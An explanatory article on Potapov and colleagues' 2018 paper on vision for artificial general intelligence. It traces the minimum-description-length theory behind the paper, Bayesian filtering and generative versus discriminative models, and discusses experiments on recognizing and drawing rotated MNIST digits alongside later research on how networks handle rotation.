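# Alexey Potapov and colleagues on the vision system an AGI needs

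## The 2018 paper and the machine-vision work behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and solve problems across many domains. *Vision System for AGI* (2018), by Alexey Potapov, Sergey Rodionov, Maxim Peterson, Oleg Scherbakov, Innokentii Zhdanov and Nikolai Skorobogatko, discusses how such a machine might see. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AGI conference held in Prague in August 2018. All six worked for the SingularityNET Foundation in the Netherlands. Potapov, Peterson, Scherbakov and Zhdanov also belonged to ITMO University in St Petersburg, and Rodionov and Skorobogatko to Novamente, an American company.

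In their 2018 paper, Potapov and colleagues asked which frameworks and architectures a vision system for AGI requires. They argued that seeing means recovering a description of the scene within a generative model that can learn, helped by fast recognition networks. They judged that the models of the time fell far short of this.

Suppose someone photographs a mug on a kitchen table. A discriminative model maps the photograph straight to an answer, such as the label "mug", without modelling how the photograph arose. A generative model works in the opposite direction, producing an image from a description of the scene (a white mug, handle to the left, lamp overhead). This description is called latent because the camera records only light, and a viewer has to infer the mug, its pose and the lamp. Potapov and colleagues write x for the image and z for the latent description.

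Early symbolic AI treated vision as a peripheral function that supplied input to a reasoning system, and many later cognitive architectures (software designs for a whole mind) still needed external modules to process images. Computer vision had split into separate tasks such as object detection, stereo vision and shadow detection. Potapov and colleagues did not believe that a general vision system would reduce to a set of such tasks. Potapov had previously worked on one of them, matching aerial photographs.

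### Matching photographs that do not look alike

Two photographs of the same valley, taken in July and January, may match in almost no pixels. Snow turns dark fields white, and brightness means something different if the photographs come from different kinds of sensor. A program that overlays them and compares brightness will therefore fail. Outlines are more stable, since the edge of a road is still there in winter.

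In the 1990s, researchers at the Vavilov State Optical Institute in St Petersburg used a neural network to match outlines between images. Lutsiv, Mikhalkova and Yachnaya (2025) describe the method in *Image structural analysis and adaptive resonance in artificial neural networks*. The program first reduced each image to straight segments and the angles between them. The network then formed a grid, with a row for each element of the first image and a column for each element of the second. The unit where a row and column met became active when the two elements resembled each other. The method tolerated noise and distortion, but the number of active connections grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of elements, so doubling the elements multiplied the connections by about sixteen. Dividing the images into regions, and matching both the regions and their contents, eased the problem.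 Later work solved it by replacing the network with a search through a tree of possible matches.

Potapov headed the institute's computer-vision laboratory until 2014 and taught at ITMO from 2007, according to Underline's speaker profile, *Alexey Potapov*. His early papers were about matching aerial photographs across seasons, viewpoints and sensors. The program he described worked on outlines arranged in a hierarchy, and many of its techniques either imitated human vision or relied on rules of thumb. It produced results but had little theory behind it. Potapov (2004) set out to supply a theory in *Image matching with the use of the minimum description length approach*.

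The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the explanation of data that allows the shortest complete description. For a pair of photographs, the description includes the transformation, such as a shift or rotation, that maps one onto the other. The right transformation shortens the description because much of the second photograph then follows from the first, while a wrong one leaves almost all of it to be described separately. Potapov's program could therefore choose the transformation that gave the shortest joint description of the pair. The theory also suggested improvements that could make the matching more reliable.

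### From one image to many

The theoretical root of MDL is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data on a universal computer. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, derive the principle by cutting that program in two. One part, m, holds the regularities and serves as the model. The other part, d, is the residual: whatever the model fails to predict. For an image a, the shortest description then has the length

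K(a) = min over m of [ l(m) + K(a | m) ]

where l(m) is the length of the model and K(a | m) is the length of the residual once the model is known. A photograph of a grey wall with three specks on it has a short description of this kind: grey everywhere, except at three listed points. Adding detail to the model pays only if it saves more bits in the residual than it costs, and this discourages a program from finding structure in noise.

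Image-analysis programs face a further difficulty, because they handle images one at a time. Consider a thousand photographs of faces. If each description has to stand alone, each must state afresh what a face looks like, and the thousand descriptions together come out far longer than one joint description of the whole collection:

K(a₁) + … + K(aₙ) ≫ K(a₁a₂…aₙ)

The remedy is to move what the images share into a program S, store S once, and describe each image on the assumption that S is available:

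K(a₁a₂…aₙ) ≈ min over S of [ l(S) + K(a₁ | S) + … + K(aₙ | S) ]

Potapov's name for S is a representation. The exact condition is that for every image in the collection there must be some m and d from which S reproduces that image. Taken alone, this is a weak demand. A program that accepts an image as its own description and prints it back would qualify, as Gurov and Potapov point out in *Investigation of OCT Images Descriptions on the Base of Representational MDL Principle* (2009), and it would be useless. So the definition needs a criterion of quality, which Potapov called representational minimum description length (RMDL). It has two parts:

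1. Within a given representation, the best model of an image minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the image described with its help.
2. For a given collection, the best representation minimizes its own length plus the total length of the best descriptions of all the images.

The second part is the new one. Ordinary MDL picks the best description of a single image within a coding scheme chosen in advance, whereas RMDL also ranks the coding schemes. Potapov and Rodionov add that S cannot simply be merged with m, because S describes a class of problems and m describes one instance of that class.

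Splitting the problem this way also makes the search much faster. Suppose ten images each need a model of 20 bits. A blind search for all ten models jointly would involve about 2²⁰⁰ combinations, while ten separate searches would involve about ten million candidates in total. Finding S multiplies both figures by the same factor. However, separate descriptions miss any remaining regularities shared by several images.

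No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so anyone who wants to apply RMDL has to write down explicit codes and count their bits. Potapov (2008), in *Comparative analysis of structural representations of images*, did this for several methods of dividing images into regions and found that the best method for aerial images differed from the best one for indoor images. Straight segments and second-order curves, such as arcs of ellipses, were useful for describing outlines, but higher-order curves added little. Another early application was to human perception, where Gestalt psychologists had long held that people group visual elements by similarity, nearness and the like. Potapov and Petrochenko (2008), in *Quantitative description of the laws of perceptual grouping*, reported experiments in which the chance that a person would pick out a figure depended mainly on how many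 bits are saved by describing the figure separately from its surroundings. This is some evidence that description length tracks something in human vision.

### Counting bits in tissue scans

The clearest worked example comes from ITMO, where Gurov and Potapov applied the rule to optical coherence tomography, a non-invasive method for imaging the fine internal structure of tissue. These scans look unlike ordinary photographs, and common sense is little help in interpreting them. Gurov and Potapov compared three representations for finding the layers of the tissue and any inclusions in them.

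The simplest model treats every pixel as an independent draw from one distribution of brightness values. The length of an image's description in bits is then the number of pixels times the entropy of the brightness values (the average number of bits per pixel that an ideal code needs), plus the length of the code table.

A richer representation divides the scan into regions and gives each its own distribution. Pixels within a region resemble each other, so entropy falls, but every region needs its own code table and a description of its border. The border can continue in one of eight directions from each point, so describing it takes three bits per point.

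The third representation keeps the regions and fits a smooth trend to the brightness within each one, so only the trend's few parameters and the departures from it need coding. This should help because tissue absorbs light, which makes a uniform layer grow darker with depth. A program that looks for regions of constant brightness tends to cut such a layer into false sub-layers.

For the two richer representations, the program started from many small regions and repeatedly merged the pair of regions that shortened the description most. Gurov and Potapov reported the resulting description lengths, in bits, for five scans. The first two show clear layers, and the other three contain inclusions.

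| Scan | No regions | Regions | Regions with smooth brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212,204 | 184,672 | 175,096 |
| 2 | 231,201 | 212,268 | 207,864 |
| 3 | 235,566 | 219,641 | 215,066 |
| 4 | 236,421 | 213,105 | 206,204 |
| 5 | 225,355 | 199,267 | 194,743 |

On the first scan, using regions saved 27,532 bits and adding the smooth trend saved another 9,576, about 17 per cent in total. The order of description lengths was the same across 20 scans. Using regions shortened the descriptions by an average factor of 1.10, and adding the smooth trend shortened them by a further factor of 1.03. The regions also ran horizontally, as tissue layers do, although nobody had programmed that in.

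The example shows that rival ways of describing an image can be compared by a single measure. Previously, each segmentation method had its own criterion of success, and the criteria were not comparable. The example does not show whether a shorter description helps a doctor, because Gurov and Potapov judged the regions by eye, as "visually plausible", and did not test them against diagnoses.

They also left out the length of the representations themselves, which the rule strictly requires, reasoning that the three differ little in length. The omission looks harmless, because the smooth trend saves 29,980 bits on the five printed scans alone, and the code for fitting it would have to take up almost four kilobytes to cancel that gain.

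The measure can also reveal where a representation works poorly, as it did in a second ITMO study, *Analysis of a Model of Visual-System Cells* (Potapov, Gurov and Averkin, 2009, in Russian). The study extended the representation by regions with Gabor functions, small patches of wave pattern that approximate the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Each patch took 20 bits to encode, but the addition shortened the descriptions of natural textures by 5.4 per cent on average and helped with 99 per cent of them. It helped with only 28 per cent of artificial textures. Gabor functions were evidently unsuited to many man-made patterns, and the researchers could see this from the bit count without inspecting the images.

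### Feedback, learned features and robots

In all these examples, the program describes an image mostly at one level, that of regions. But a road in an aerial photograph is a patch of pixels, a pair of edges and part of a road network. In *Analysis of Properties for Hierarchical Image Representation in Modern Computer Vision Systems*, Vasiliev, Gurov and Potapov found that widely used methods worked mainly at a single level, which limited their ability to distinguish classes of object, and they argued for hierarchical representations.

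Potapov and Rodionov explain why a program that builds a hierarchy from the bottom up can miss the best description of an image. Such a program finds the best model of the image, treats that model as new data, finds the best model of it, and so on, setting the residual aside as noise each time. The total length of a hierarchical description is the sum of the residuals at every level plus the length of the topmost model, so the choice that gives the shortest description at one level can make the whole description longer. For example, if a parked lorry hides part of a road's edge, the shortest description of the pixels alone has two edges, one on each side of the lorry. At the level of roads, one unbroken edge is shorter to describe, but a program that has already chosen two edges will never find it.

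Searching all levels at once would avoid the mistake but take too much computation to be practical. Potapov's compromise, which goes back to his 2007 paper on feedback in machine vision, borrows from adaptive resonance, Stephen Grossberg's 1970s theory of how the brain combines incoming signals with expectations. Each level keeps several candidate descriptions instead of one. Candidates at different levels then support or suppress each other, with support measured by the total description length. The program keeps the candidates that fit together across all levels.

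Potapov and Rodionov give the derivation but no experiment. Practical evidence comes from Lutsiv and colleagues, who use the term broadly for any such two-way exchange between levels. In the Vavilov institute's two-level network, feedback changed which outline elements belonged to which region during matching. The later tree search used the same idea to match images that had changed drastically. These programs relied on well-chosen outline elements as well as feedback, so their success does not show how much the feedback contributed.

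If a representation is a program that can be scored, a computer can in principle search for a better one, so a human doesn't have to design the features a vision system uses. Potapov, Malyshev and colleagues (2010), in *New paradigm of learnable computer vision algorithms*, reported a method that learned local features in this way. They stated that it outperformed several popular methods with fixed features, including SURF, a standard hand-designed technique that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each using a fixed procedure. Their summary doesn't give the margin or the test set, so the claim deserves less weight than the bit counts above. Learning features was still a sound direction. Within a few years, neural networks that learned their own features had replaced hand-designed features in most of computer vision, though they learned mainly from labelled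 examples rather than by minimizing description length.

In the same year, at the Vavilov institute, Potapov (2010) surveyed the state of robot vision in *Problems of implementing the visual systems of robots for indeterminate media*. He concentrated on household robots, because they have to work in rooms their makers have never seen, with cheap cameras and no human operator. The core technique was again matching distinctive points between two views. A robot computes a list of numbers for the neighbourhood of each point and pairs the points whose lists are closest. Sony's robot dog AIBO recognized printed command cards in this way. But the lists stay stable only under simple changes of geometry and brightness, and Potapov concluded that all such methods work only where scenes and viewing conditions vary little. They also did not close what he called the semantic gap, the distance between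 an array of pixel values and the terms in which people give a robot its tasks. He argued that closing it would take systems that understand images and that connect with attention, learning and knowledge. The paper is a survey and measures no failure rates, but its conclusion is already close to the starting point of the 2018 paper.

In the 2018 paper, Potapov and colleagues keep the central test of RMDL, that an image is understood when a compact description can rebuild it, though they do not mention RMDL or count bits. They write that generating images is usually a "means to ensure that the description of data is complete" rather than an aim in itself. A discriminative model discards whatever does not bear on its answer, and nobody knows how much that is. Potapov and colleagues apply the same test to a system that keeps learning. When its recognition network changes to accommodate new objects,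 the generative model must still be able to reconstruct the original images from the network's descriptions. They also keep the earlier division between model and residual, suggesting that a generative model of a face need not contain a concept for each strand of hair and can treat the strands as noise.

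## The theoretical argument: what perception has to compute

Potapov and colleagues objected that the external image modules of cognitive architectures connect only loosely to the rest of the system, which limits what the system can do in the physical world. Systems built up from perception, on the other hand, were far from solving symbolic problems. Six years earlier, in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) had argued that no combination of narrow methods would produce general intelligence, much as no collection of single-purpose automata amounts to a computer. They thought perception could not be a self-contained module either. People can learn to recognize stimuli with almost any kind of regularity, but it is easy to find stimuli on which a program with a restricted representation fails.

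In their 2018 paper, Potapov and colleagues state their belief that seeing does not reduce to a set of narrow tasks, but give little argument for it. An invented example shows why it is plausible. The brightness of a patch in a photograph is roughly the share of light that the surface reflects, multiplied by the light falling on it. White paper that reflects 80 per cent of the light has a brightness of 0.4 in half light, and so does grey paper that reflects 40 per cent in full light. Suppose a shadow detector reports half light and a separate material classifier reports grey paper. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they imply a brightness of 0.2, half of what the camera recorded. This counts against modules that work in isolation, but it does not rule out separate modules that check their answers against each other.

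### From an ideal agent to a vision problem

Potapov and colleagues start their derivation from an agent with unlimited computing power. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, considers every program that could have produced the data so far. If x is the data, U a universal computer and l(μ) the length of program μ in bits, the probability of x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(μ)), summed over all programs μ whose output on U begins with x.

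Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The method discards programs that predict wrongly and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the rule from general demands on a predictor, such as that its initial preference between programs should depend only on their length and on what is at stake. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, adds actions and rewards. It considers the futures that the remaining programs predict for each action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent has no separate faculty of sight and handles images as part of its data.

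Nobody can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that its standard form is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. A version that accepts slightly less than the maximum reward is limit computable, but a program may still take impractically long to settle. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a rough working substitute in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their largest test was a version of the game Pacman in which the agent received 16 bits at each step, covering nearby walls, visible ghosts, the smell and sight of food, and whether a power pill was active. A grey photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, has 80,000 bits. Potapov and colleagues cite this gap as the reason AIXI's unified treatment of perception and action is not enough.

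So they look for a boundary between the visual system and the rest of the mind. They assign the current image to perception and the whole history to memory. At time t, the world is in a state zₜ that the agent cannot observe directly. An environment model μ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ) gives the probability of each new state, given the previous state and the agent's action. An observation model o(xₜ | zₜ) gives the probability of each image, given the state.

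This division rules nothing out, because z can be anything, even a complete record of past images and actions. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes more generally that every random process fits the scheme if one takes its complete past as the state, but that this compresses nothing. Potapov and colleagues hope that a good z will be far more compact than that.

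If the agent must also discover μ and o, the problem is as hard as Solomonoff's. Potapov and colleagues therefore hold both models fixed while the agent interprets an image, and treat learning as a separate matter. Perception then means calculating

P(zₜ | xₜ) = o(xₜ | zₜ) · ∫ μ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(zₜ₋₁ | xₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁ / P(xₜ)

The integral applies the environment model to the agent's previous belief about the world to get a prior for the present moment. The observation model then raises the probability of states that fit the new image and lowers the rest. Dividing by P(xₜ) makes the probabilities add up to one.

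Roboticists call this calculation Bayesian filtering. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues teach it in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) as part of how a robot works out where it is. The 2018 notation is a little loose because P(zₜ₋₁ | xₜ₋₁), read literally, is a belief based on the previous image alone. The formula is exact only if the previous belief summarizes the whole history of images and actions, as it does in the step-by-step derivation in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025).

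### A chair in a dark room

The effect of the prior is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. A household robot sees a dim shape that could be a chair or a dog. An image like this one has a probability of 0.3 if the shape is a chair and 0.6 if it is a dog. With even priors, the probability of a chair is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.33

But the lights were on a moment ago, and the robot was then 95 per cent sure that it was looking at a chair. Suppose also that whatever stands in that spot stays the same from one moment to the next with probability 0.95, and otherwise changes to the other thing. The prior for a chair is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the same dim image gives

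0.3 × 0.905 / (0.3 × 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.095) = 0.83

A recognizer trained on equal numbers of chairs and dogs would answer "dog" both times, because its priors are fixed and it cannot use what the robot already knows. Potapov and colleagues make this point in general terms and note that people constantly use predictions from prior knowledge, for example to recognize objects in a familiar dark room.

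Two more images with the same likelihoods would lower the filter's probability of a chair to 0.66 and then 0.47. This is reasonable if each image is independent evidence. But if one shadow causes the same misleading shape each time, the robot is counting a single piece of evidence three times. Including the lighting in z fixes this.

The robot in this example can correct for the new prior without a generative model of images. The recognizer's answer of 0.33 against 0.67 contains the likelihood ratio, one to two, and combining this with the new prior gives 0.83. The correction is easy for two categories, but a complete scene has too many possible combinations of objects, poses and lamps for any recognizer to list a probability for each. Potapov and colleagues therefore want the recognizer to propose states that fit the image well, while the generative model supplies expectations from the top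 down. They suggest that adaptive resonance might unite the two processes in one iterative search.

### Recognition as compiled inference

Searching through scene descriptions for each new image is slower than using a recognition network. Potapov and Rodionov had explained how the two are related in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2014, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider). Specialization fixes one input of a general program to produce a faster program that works only for that input value. For example, a program that raises x to the power n needs a loop, but with n fixed at 2 it reduces to x · x. Similarly, an interpreter takes any program and its data as inputs, and fixing the program produces a compiled version of that program.

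Let S(g, x) be a general search procedure that takes any generative model g and any image x and returns the most probable description of the scene. Fixing g gives a program ν with

ν(x) = S(g, x) for every image x

ν is a discriminative model that maps an image directly to the description the search would have found. In practice, a trained network only approximates ν.

The comparison with compiling explains why recognizers are brittle. Suppose a kitchen gets red lamps. In a generative model that represents lighting separately, only the lamp colour changes, and the search procedure stays the same. In a recognition network, assumptions about lighting are spread through the connection weights with everything else, so the whole network may need retraining. Potapov and colleagues compare discriminative models to reflexes, which are efficient at one task and of little use outside it. In a Moscow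 talk that March, *Universality and efficient inference*, Potapov (2018) had listed similar weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for large training sets and difficulty transferring knowledge between tasks.

Complete specialization is not always possible. If the generative model can express any program, no fixed procedure will recover the right program directly from its output. But a range of methods lies between blind search and direct recognition, and Potapov and Rodionov (2018) tested one of them in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines pairs of them to make new ones. Potapov and Rodionov trained a neural network to do the combining, with the problem as one of its inputs. They compared this method with an ordinary genetic algorithm and with a network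 that went directly from problem to answer.

The best method depended on the problem. On systems of five linear equations, the direct network never learned a good mapping. The genetic algorithm with trained combining needed only a few rounds, far fewer than the ordinary genetic algorithm, but its final answers were slightly less precise. When fitting a simple classifier to 20 data points, the direct network did as well as a standard software library (98.45 against 98.37 per cent correct). These problems were small and synthetic, and none involved images, but the results support the idea that fast recognition and search can work better together than either does alone.

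The 2014 paper has some evidence that the two are also easier to learn together. Potapov and Rodionov gave a program sets of short strings with a hidden regularity. One method looked for a generator S and, separately for each string, a description yᵢ from which S could rebuild it. The other looked for S together with a recognizer S′ that computes the descriptions. The cost of the search grows roughly as

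2^l(S) · Σ 2^l(yᵢ) for the generator alone, and 2^l(S) · 2^l(S′) for the pair.

If each description takes 30 bits and the recognizer 20, searching for a generator and recognizer together takes about a thousand times less computation than searching for a generator alone, even for a single string. On six-digit palindromes such as 159951, the search for a generator alone failed completely, while the paired search found an optimal solution. The paired search still missed many regularities that look simple to people, especially in strings of varying length.

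### What a vision system would need

A general vision system has to produce a full description of the scene, including objects, their shapes and poses, the reflectivity of surfaces and the sources of light, because a robot can't work out where to put its hand from a label such as "mug". Potapov and colleagues do not require the description to use human categories, since whether something is a cup or a chair depends largely on how people use it. They also doubt that still images are enough to learn from. A system trained only on stills would probably learn to divide images by texture and contour, and would need video, with changing viewpoints and objects that come and go, to separate objects from their appearance.

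The system also has to learn without labels, because nobody will annotate what an autonomous machine sees. The training signal must come from the generative model. Potapov and colleagues expect this signal to be weaker than one from labels, so good generalization matters more. They raise a related objection to the main approach in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions earn rewards without modelling its environment. If the rewards change, the agent has to retrain from scratch even though the environment is the same.

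Learning from new experience should not damage old knowledge. A machine that has never seen snowfall may have to adjust even the lowest levels of its recognizer, which could change the codes it gives familiar objects. Potapov and colleagues' test is whether the generator can still rebuild the original images, but this is too weak a safeguard by itself. If the recognizer and generator change together, they could swap the codes for cups and bowls and still rebuild every image, but memories stored in the old codes would be wrong. The safeguard works only if the generator also decodes the old codes as it did before.

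A similar concern applies to the state space as a whole. Arbitrary changes to the environment model μ can change what the states z are, which makes the observation model that translates states into images obsolete. Potapov and colleagues conclude that all environment models should share one state space, which can be extended but not replaced. People don't have to rewrite their memories in terms of atoms when they learn about atoms, or retrain their eyes when they learn Maxwell's equations.

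Vision needs memory because a single image contains little information about a large world. A recognizer should estimate only what the image gives information about, and the image alone is often not enough even for that. For example, a robot that maps a building while tracking its own position obtains the three-dimensional coordinates of points by matching points in the current image with the map it has already built, and then updates the map. Estimating the visible part of zₜ therefore requires both reading from memory and writing to it, and Potapov and colleagues admit that this makes the boundary of the visual system rather vague.

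Finally, they want generative and discriminative models to work together at all levels, from pixels to objects. People can react properly to a sudden event before they understand what it was, which suggests a fast path from the image to a description of the scene. The lower levels of that path can stay mostly fixed. When engineers adapt a network trained on a large image collection to a new task, the upper layers change and the lowest hardly do. Levels should therefore be more open to extension the higher they are.

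### How much physics and geometry to build in

Potapov and colleagues are openly undecided about whether a general intelligence should learn how its sensors work or be given that knowledge. In principle, it should be able to work out a suitable model for any sensor by itself, including the number of dimensions of space and the way light travels. But they see no practical reason to make a machine rediscover what it will certainly need, so they suggest supplying three-dimensional scenes and the laws of projection in advance, by hand or by pre-training.

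Potapov and colleagues worry that a built-in model would be too narrow. An AGI may have to interpret images of anything from atoms to galaxies, taken with special instruments, and even photorealistic rendering software cannot produce every image found in reality. For example, a model that assumes opaque surfaces lit from outside would be wrong for the tissue scans that Gurov and Potapov studied, because the light in those scans comes back from inside the tissue. Potapov and colleagues settle on an observation model that can learn and an environment model learned mostly from scratch, but they don't decide how much the observation model should know at the start. They call the strength of the priors a "really controversial" question.

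### Labels, descriptions and pixels

Potapov and colleagues state that discriminative models do not support unsupervised learning. This is true of networks trained on labels, which were the usual kind in 2018, but it does not follow for every network that maps images to descriptions and cannot generate images. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns without labels to give similar codes to two crops of the same picture and different codes to different pictures. The Simons Foundation's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision*, an account of a debate among neuroscientists and AI researchers, describes this method as a hybrid with features of both discriminative and generative models. Several participants doubted that dividing models into these two kinds was useful at all. Self-supervised encoders, which take their training signal from the images themselves,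 have since become central to computer vision. They weaken the claim about labels, but the worry about lost information remains, since a network that learns to ignore the difference between two crops may discard facts that a robot needs.

The other doubtful step is the inference that a system that needs a latent description must also generate pixels. The filtering equation requires a score for how well each candidate state fits the image. In the chair example, the robot could use the scores 0.3 and 0.6 without drawing a chair. It could also compute the scores from features instead of pixels. If the features f(x) keep everything in the image that bears on z, then P(z | f(x)) = P(z | x). But it is hard to know whether they do. Rebuilding the image from the features is one way to check, but a very demanding one, because it also tests for details that no useful description would contain.

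Potapov and colleagues also argue for generating images down to the pixel because people can see hot pixels, which are single dots on a monitor that stay lit when they should not. They say people would miss these dots if the generative model in human vision stopped at convolutional features. The observation shows that human vision can preserve very fine detail. But a recognizer with small enough filters could also detect a dot that differs from its surroundings and pass its location upwards without generating anything. The argument therefore counts against systems that keep only coarse features, but it leaves open whether a vision system has to generate pixels. It is also in tension with the paper's suggestion that a generative model may treat single hairs and specks of dust as noise. A hot pixel is no larger than a speck of dust, so a model that can ignore dust needs some rule for noticing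 hot pixels. Potapov and colleagues come closest to such a rule when they remark that people are usually unaware of fine details unless they pay special attention to them.

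## The experiments with rotated digits

Potapov and colleagues tested whether the networks of 2018 could recognize and draw handwritten digits at angles they had not been trained on. This was a small part of what the researchers wanted a vision system to do. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel scans.

### Threes and fours upside down

Potapov and colleagues left 6 and 9 out of the recognition test because each looks like the other upside down. They trained networks on six of the remaining digits at every angle, but on 3 and 4 only within 45 degrees of upright. They then tested the networks on 3s and 4s within 45 degrees of upside down.

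A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can detect a stroke anywhere in it. It has no equivalent mechanism for rotation. Potapov and colleagues traced this to fixed connections: the part of a network that performs some function always receives its data from the same neurons, and convolution only repeats this pattern at other positions.

Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017, make the connections between neurons partly flexible. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output encodes both the presence of a part and its pose. Each capsule uses the pose of its part to predict the pose of the larger object the part might belong to, so a capsule that detects a tilted stroke predicts a 4 with the same tilt. When the predictions of several capsules agree, the network sends the outputs of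 those capsules to the capsule for that object. Potapov and colleagues tried two versions, which differ in how they measure agreement.

| Network | 3 and 4 near upright (training images) | 3 and 4 near upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Capsules, dynamic routing | 99.04% | 1.05% |
| Capsules, EM routing | 98.27% | 12.92% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | not reported | 1.02% |

Random guessing among eight digits would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Two of the networks did far worse, so they must have systematically mistaken upside-down 3s and 4s for other digits. Potapov and colleagues describe the third as guessing at random, which fits its score, but a network that recognized a quarter of the 3s and none of the 4s would score about the same.

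These results count against the networks less than they seem to, because in the training images an upside-down digit is never a 3 or a 4. If every digit supplied equally many images, 3s and 4s made up 57 per cent of the digits near upright and none of the rest. Orientation was therefore evidence about identity. A network could fit the training data perfectly with the rule that an upside-down digit is neither a 3 nor a 4, and it would then score zero on the test. The rule that a digit keeps its identity at every angle fits the same data equally well. The test therefore shows that these networks do not treat rotation as independent of identity, but not that they failed to learn anything the data established.

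One could reply that people do assume an object remains the same when it is rotated. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, give the example of a child who handles toys in every pose but sees heavy furniture in only a few. Most people would still recognize a sofa upside down in a removal van. A machine that learns from limited experience needs some such assumption, because it will never see every object at every angle. But the assumption can't always hold, since a 6 and a 9 differ only by rotation. Perin and Deny also note that children learning to read must first unlearn treating mirror images as the same.

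A generative model could allow for both points, because it keeps its priors separate from its knowledge of how images arise. The training images of 3s are evidence of how often 3s appear upside down, while the model can learn what an upside-down 3 looks like from the other digits, if it uses a single procedure to rotate all of them. An upside-down 3 would then be improbable but recognizable, as long as its prior probability was not exactly zero. This is a better argument for generative models than the test scores are.

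### Whether rotation carries over between classes

The underlying observation predates 2018. *A hierarchical framework for object recognition* (2014) stated that when a deep network learns to recognize one class of object at every position, the ability does not transfer to other classes. Later experiments tested this with better controls.

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. The largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had five. They rotated every image by a random angle, so orientation carried no information about class, and measured how much a network's outputs changed when they rotated a test image. The outputs were fairly stable for the large classes but much less stable for the small ones. The pattern persisted when every class had the same number of original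 characters and only the number of rotated copies differed. The correlation in the 2018 test therefore can't be the only cause of poor transfer.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, removed the correlation another way, by keeping every digit within 72 degrees of upright during training. A small ordinary network scored 74 to 79 per cent at the angles it had seen and 25 to 32 per cent at the others. The test used nine digits, so guessing would score 11 per cent. The networks and images differ from those of 2018, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scores near 1 per cent were partly due to the special treatment of 3 and 4. It also shows that accuracy still falls sharply at unseen angles when every digit is treated alike.

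Perin and Deny offer an explanation for this failure. They trained three common kinds of network on digits at eight angles, leaving out only the upright pose of one digit. The networks were far less accurate on that pose than on the rest. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

Their theory considers networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network predicts the label of a new image from the labels of the training images, relying most on those it treats as similar, and its architecture fixes the measure of similarity. In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each consisting of one image at N angles. The error on a missing angle is

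ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

Perin and Deny obtain the λs by arranging the images in a ring, alternating between the classes, and splitting the similarities around the ring into frequencies. λ_N is the strength of the highest frequency, which alternates from each image to the next, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. If the error is below 1, the prediction is on the correct side of zero.

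Moving the classes apart strengthens the alternating pattern, which makes the numerator smaller. Spacing the angles more closely adds frequencies with very small λ, which makes the denominator larger. In both cases the network succeeds because the missing image has close neighbours with the right label, and it doesn't have to learn what rotation is. This supports Potapov and colleagues' claim that convolutional networks can only interpolate within their training data.

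The theory needs further approximations for real digits, although it matched the behaviour of ordinary trained networks fairly well. Perin and Deny cannot rule out that other networks or training regimes learn the symmetry. They suggest that networks biased towards the shortest description of a data set might do better, but add that progress in this area has been limited. Their suggestion is close to the idea behind RMDL.

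Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found more transfer than this would suggest. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 model aeroplanes, showing between 10 and 40 of them from all directions and the rest from a narrow range. The networks then recognized the rest in some new orientations at rates well above chance, and did better when more objects had been shown from all directions. The improvement came mainly in views that amounted to a familiar view rotated within the plane of the image, as in the digit test. In orientations that were not close to familiar views in this or a similar way, accuracy was at chance or below.

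Cooper and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared features. If a unit learns to respond to a wing at any angle on the fully seen aeroplanes, it will also respond to the wings of the others. Digits share fewer distinctive parts, and the 2018 networks had only six digits to learn about rotation from. The claim that convolutional networks merely interpolate therefore describes the digit experiments well but is too strong as a general statement.

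### Drawing a digit at a new angle

Potapov and colleagues ran a second experiment on generation. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it. They gave the network an upright digit, added the sine and cosine of an angle to the code, and trained it to produce the digit rotated by that angle. They trained it on most digits at all angles, but on 4 and 9 only over a limited range.

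The autoencoder could rotate a new 3 to any angle, but when it had to rotate a 4 beyond the range of angles it had seen for 4s, it drew a different digit. The same thing happened when it had to shift digits instead of rotating them, which is surprising for a convolutional network. Potapov and colleagues explain that the filters can draw a stroke anywhere, but the code must first activate them in the right place. The connections from the code to each place learn independently, so training the network to draw a 4 in one place doesn't help it draw a 4 in another. Instead, it draws the most similar digit it has learned to draw there.

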